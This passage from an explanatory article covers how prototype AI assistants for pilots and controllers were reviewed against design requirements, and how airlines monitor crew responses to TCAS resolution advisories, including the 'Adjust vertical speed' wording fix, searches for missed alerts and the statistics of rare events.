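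Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan tried the requirements on three prototypes, typically spending a day with each design team. One was FOCUS, the assistant for startled pilots. Another helped crews choose a different airport, and the third handled repetitive tasks for a tower controller, who could veto its actions. The FOCUS review raised 27 issues, including whether its guidance might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. The teams found the exercise useful and changed their designs, which suggests that the questions prompt useful discussion. Nobody measured whether the changes made the prototypes safer.

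FOCUS was too early in development for many of the questions on training and organisation, but pilots and controllers who tried the three prototypes said they would want specialised training. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation*, place training fifth in a six-step design process, after simulations with users and before monitoring in service. They concentrate on the first three steps and develop the later ones, including training, in less detail.

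### Monitoring responses in service

Kirwan says monitoring is especially important in the first six to 12 months because most AI systems keep learning. Europe's proposed rules would not let an aviation system learn in service, but its users would still learn from working with it. Within a few months, crews might discover which warnings they can safely dismiss, or stop making a check that the assistant seems to make for them.

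TCAS provides a method for monitoring this. RAs are rare enough for an airline's analysts to examine every one in the recorded flight data, as IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend. They check whether the crew reported the event, then sort the response into the same four categories as the radar study. For a climb RA, climbing at between 1,201 and 2,200 feet per minute counts as "followed".

If the response was poor, the airline discusses it with the pilots. If they have filed a report, the safety manager can approach them directly. Otherwise, one of the few people who can identify them asks them to file one. If they refuse, a group that includes a pilots' representative typically decides whether they should lose their anonymity.

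Radar shows both aircraft and covers every airline in the area. But its RA records are late and incomplete, and the software that smooths aircraft tracks can distort vertical speeds. On-board data is more precise and shows whether the autopilot was engaged, though it covers only one of the two aircraft. IATA and EUROCONTROL therefore advise airlines to work with air traffic control on serious events. The airline still has to ask the pilots why they acted as they did.

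Monitoring has already exposed a badly worded machine instruction. In TCAS version 7.0, the instruction to climb or descend more slowly was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Analysts found that some pilots increased their vertical speed instead, which made the conflict worse. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". More training might have reduced the errors, but the new wording removed the ambiguity for everyone.

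Monitoring of version 7.0 also showed that some pilots first moved the wrong way and corrected themselves within seconds. The four standard categories can miss this because they depend on the vertical speed the aircraft eventually reached. An airline monitoring an AI assistant should record the crew's first reaction as well as the outcome. For example, if a captain starts to reject a correct challenge but changes his mind when the first officer reads out the wind, other crews could learn from that.

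Analysts also need to search for cases in which the assistant should have spoken but didn't. Without this search, the airline would know how often the assistant's warnings are wrong but not how many it fails to give. For the wet-runway assistant, analysts could find every landing on a wet runway with a strong tailwind, calculate how much runway the aircraft needed, and count the unsafe landings that received no warning. For controllers, they could search radar recordings for aircraft that came too close to each other without an alert.

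A single airline may collect data slowly. In IATA's shared database of flight data, the highest rate of RAs in any altitude band was 0.209 per 1,000 flights, above 10,000 feet. If serious challenges from an AI assistant were equally rare, an airline with 500 flights a day would record about 38 a year. If 80 per cent of those were right, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the airline could easily miss a moderate decline in accuracy after a software update. IATA's database reduces this problem for TCAS by pooling records from many airlines without identifying them. By 2020, it had supplied 5,539 RAs for analysis.

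The results should also change the training. The study behind the TCAS survey recommends that airlines share what they learn from flight data with training organisations and the crews involved. IATA and EUROCONTROL suggest adding RAs to the next round of simulator refreshers when a review finds a problem. If an AI assistant's first-year log showed that crews mostly rejected correct warnings when the runway looked dry from the air, the instructor could build the next session around a runway that looks dry but isn't.
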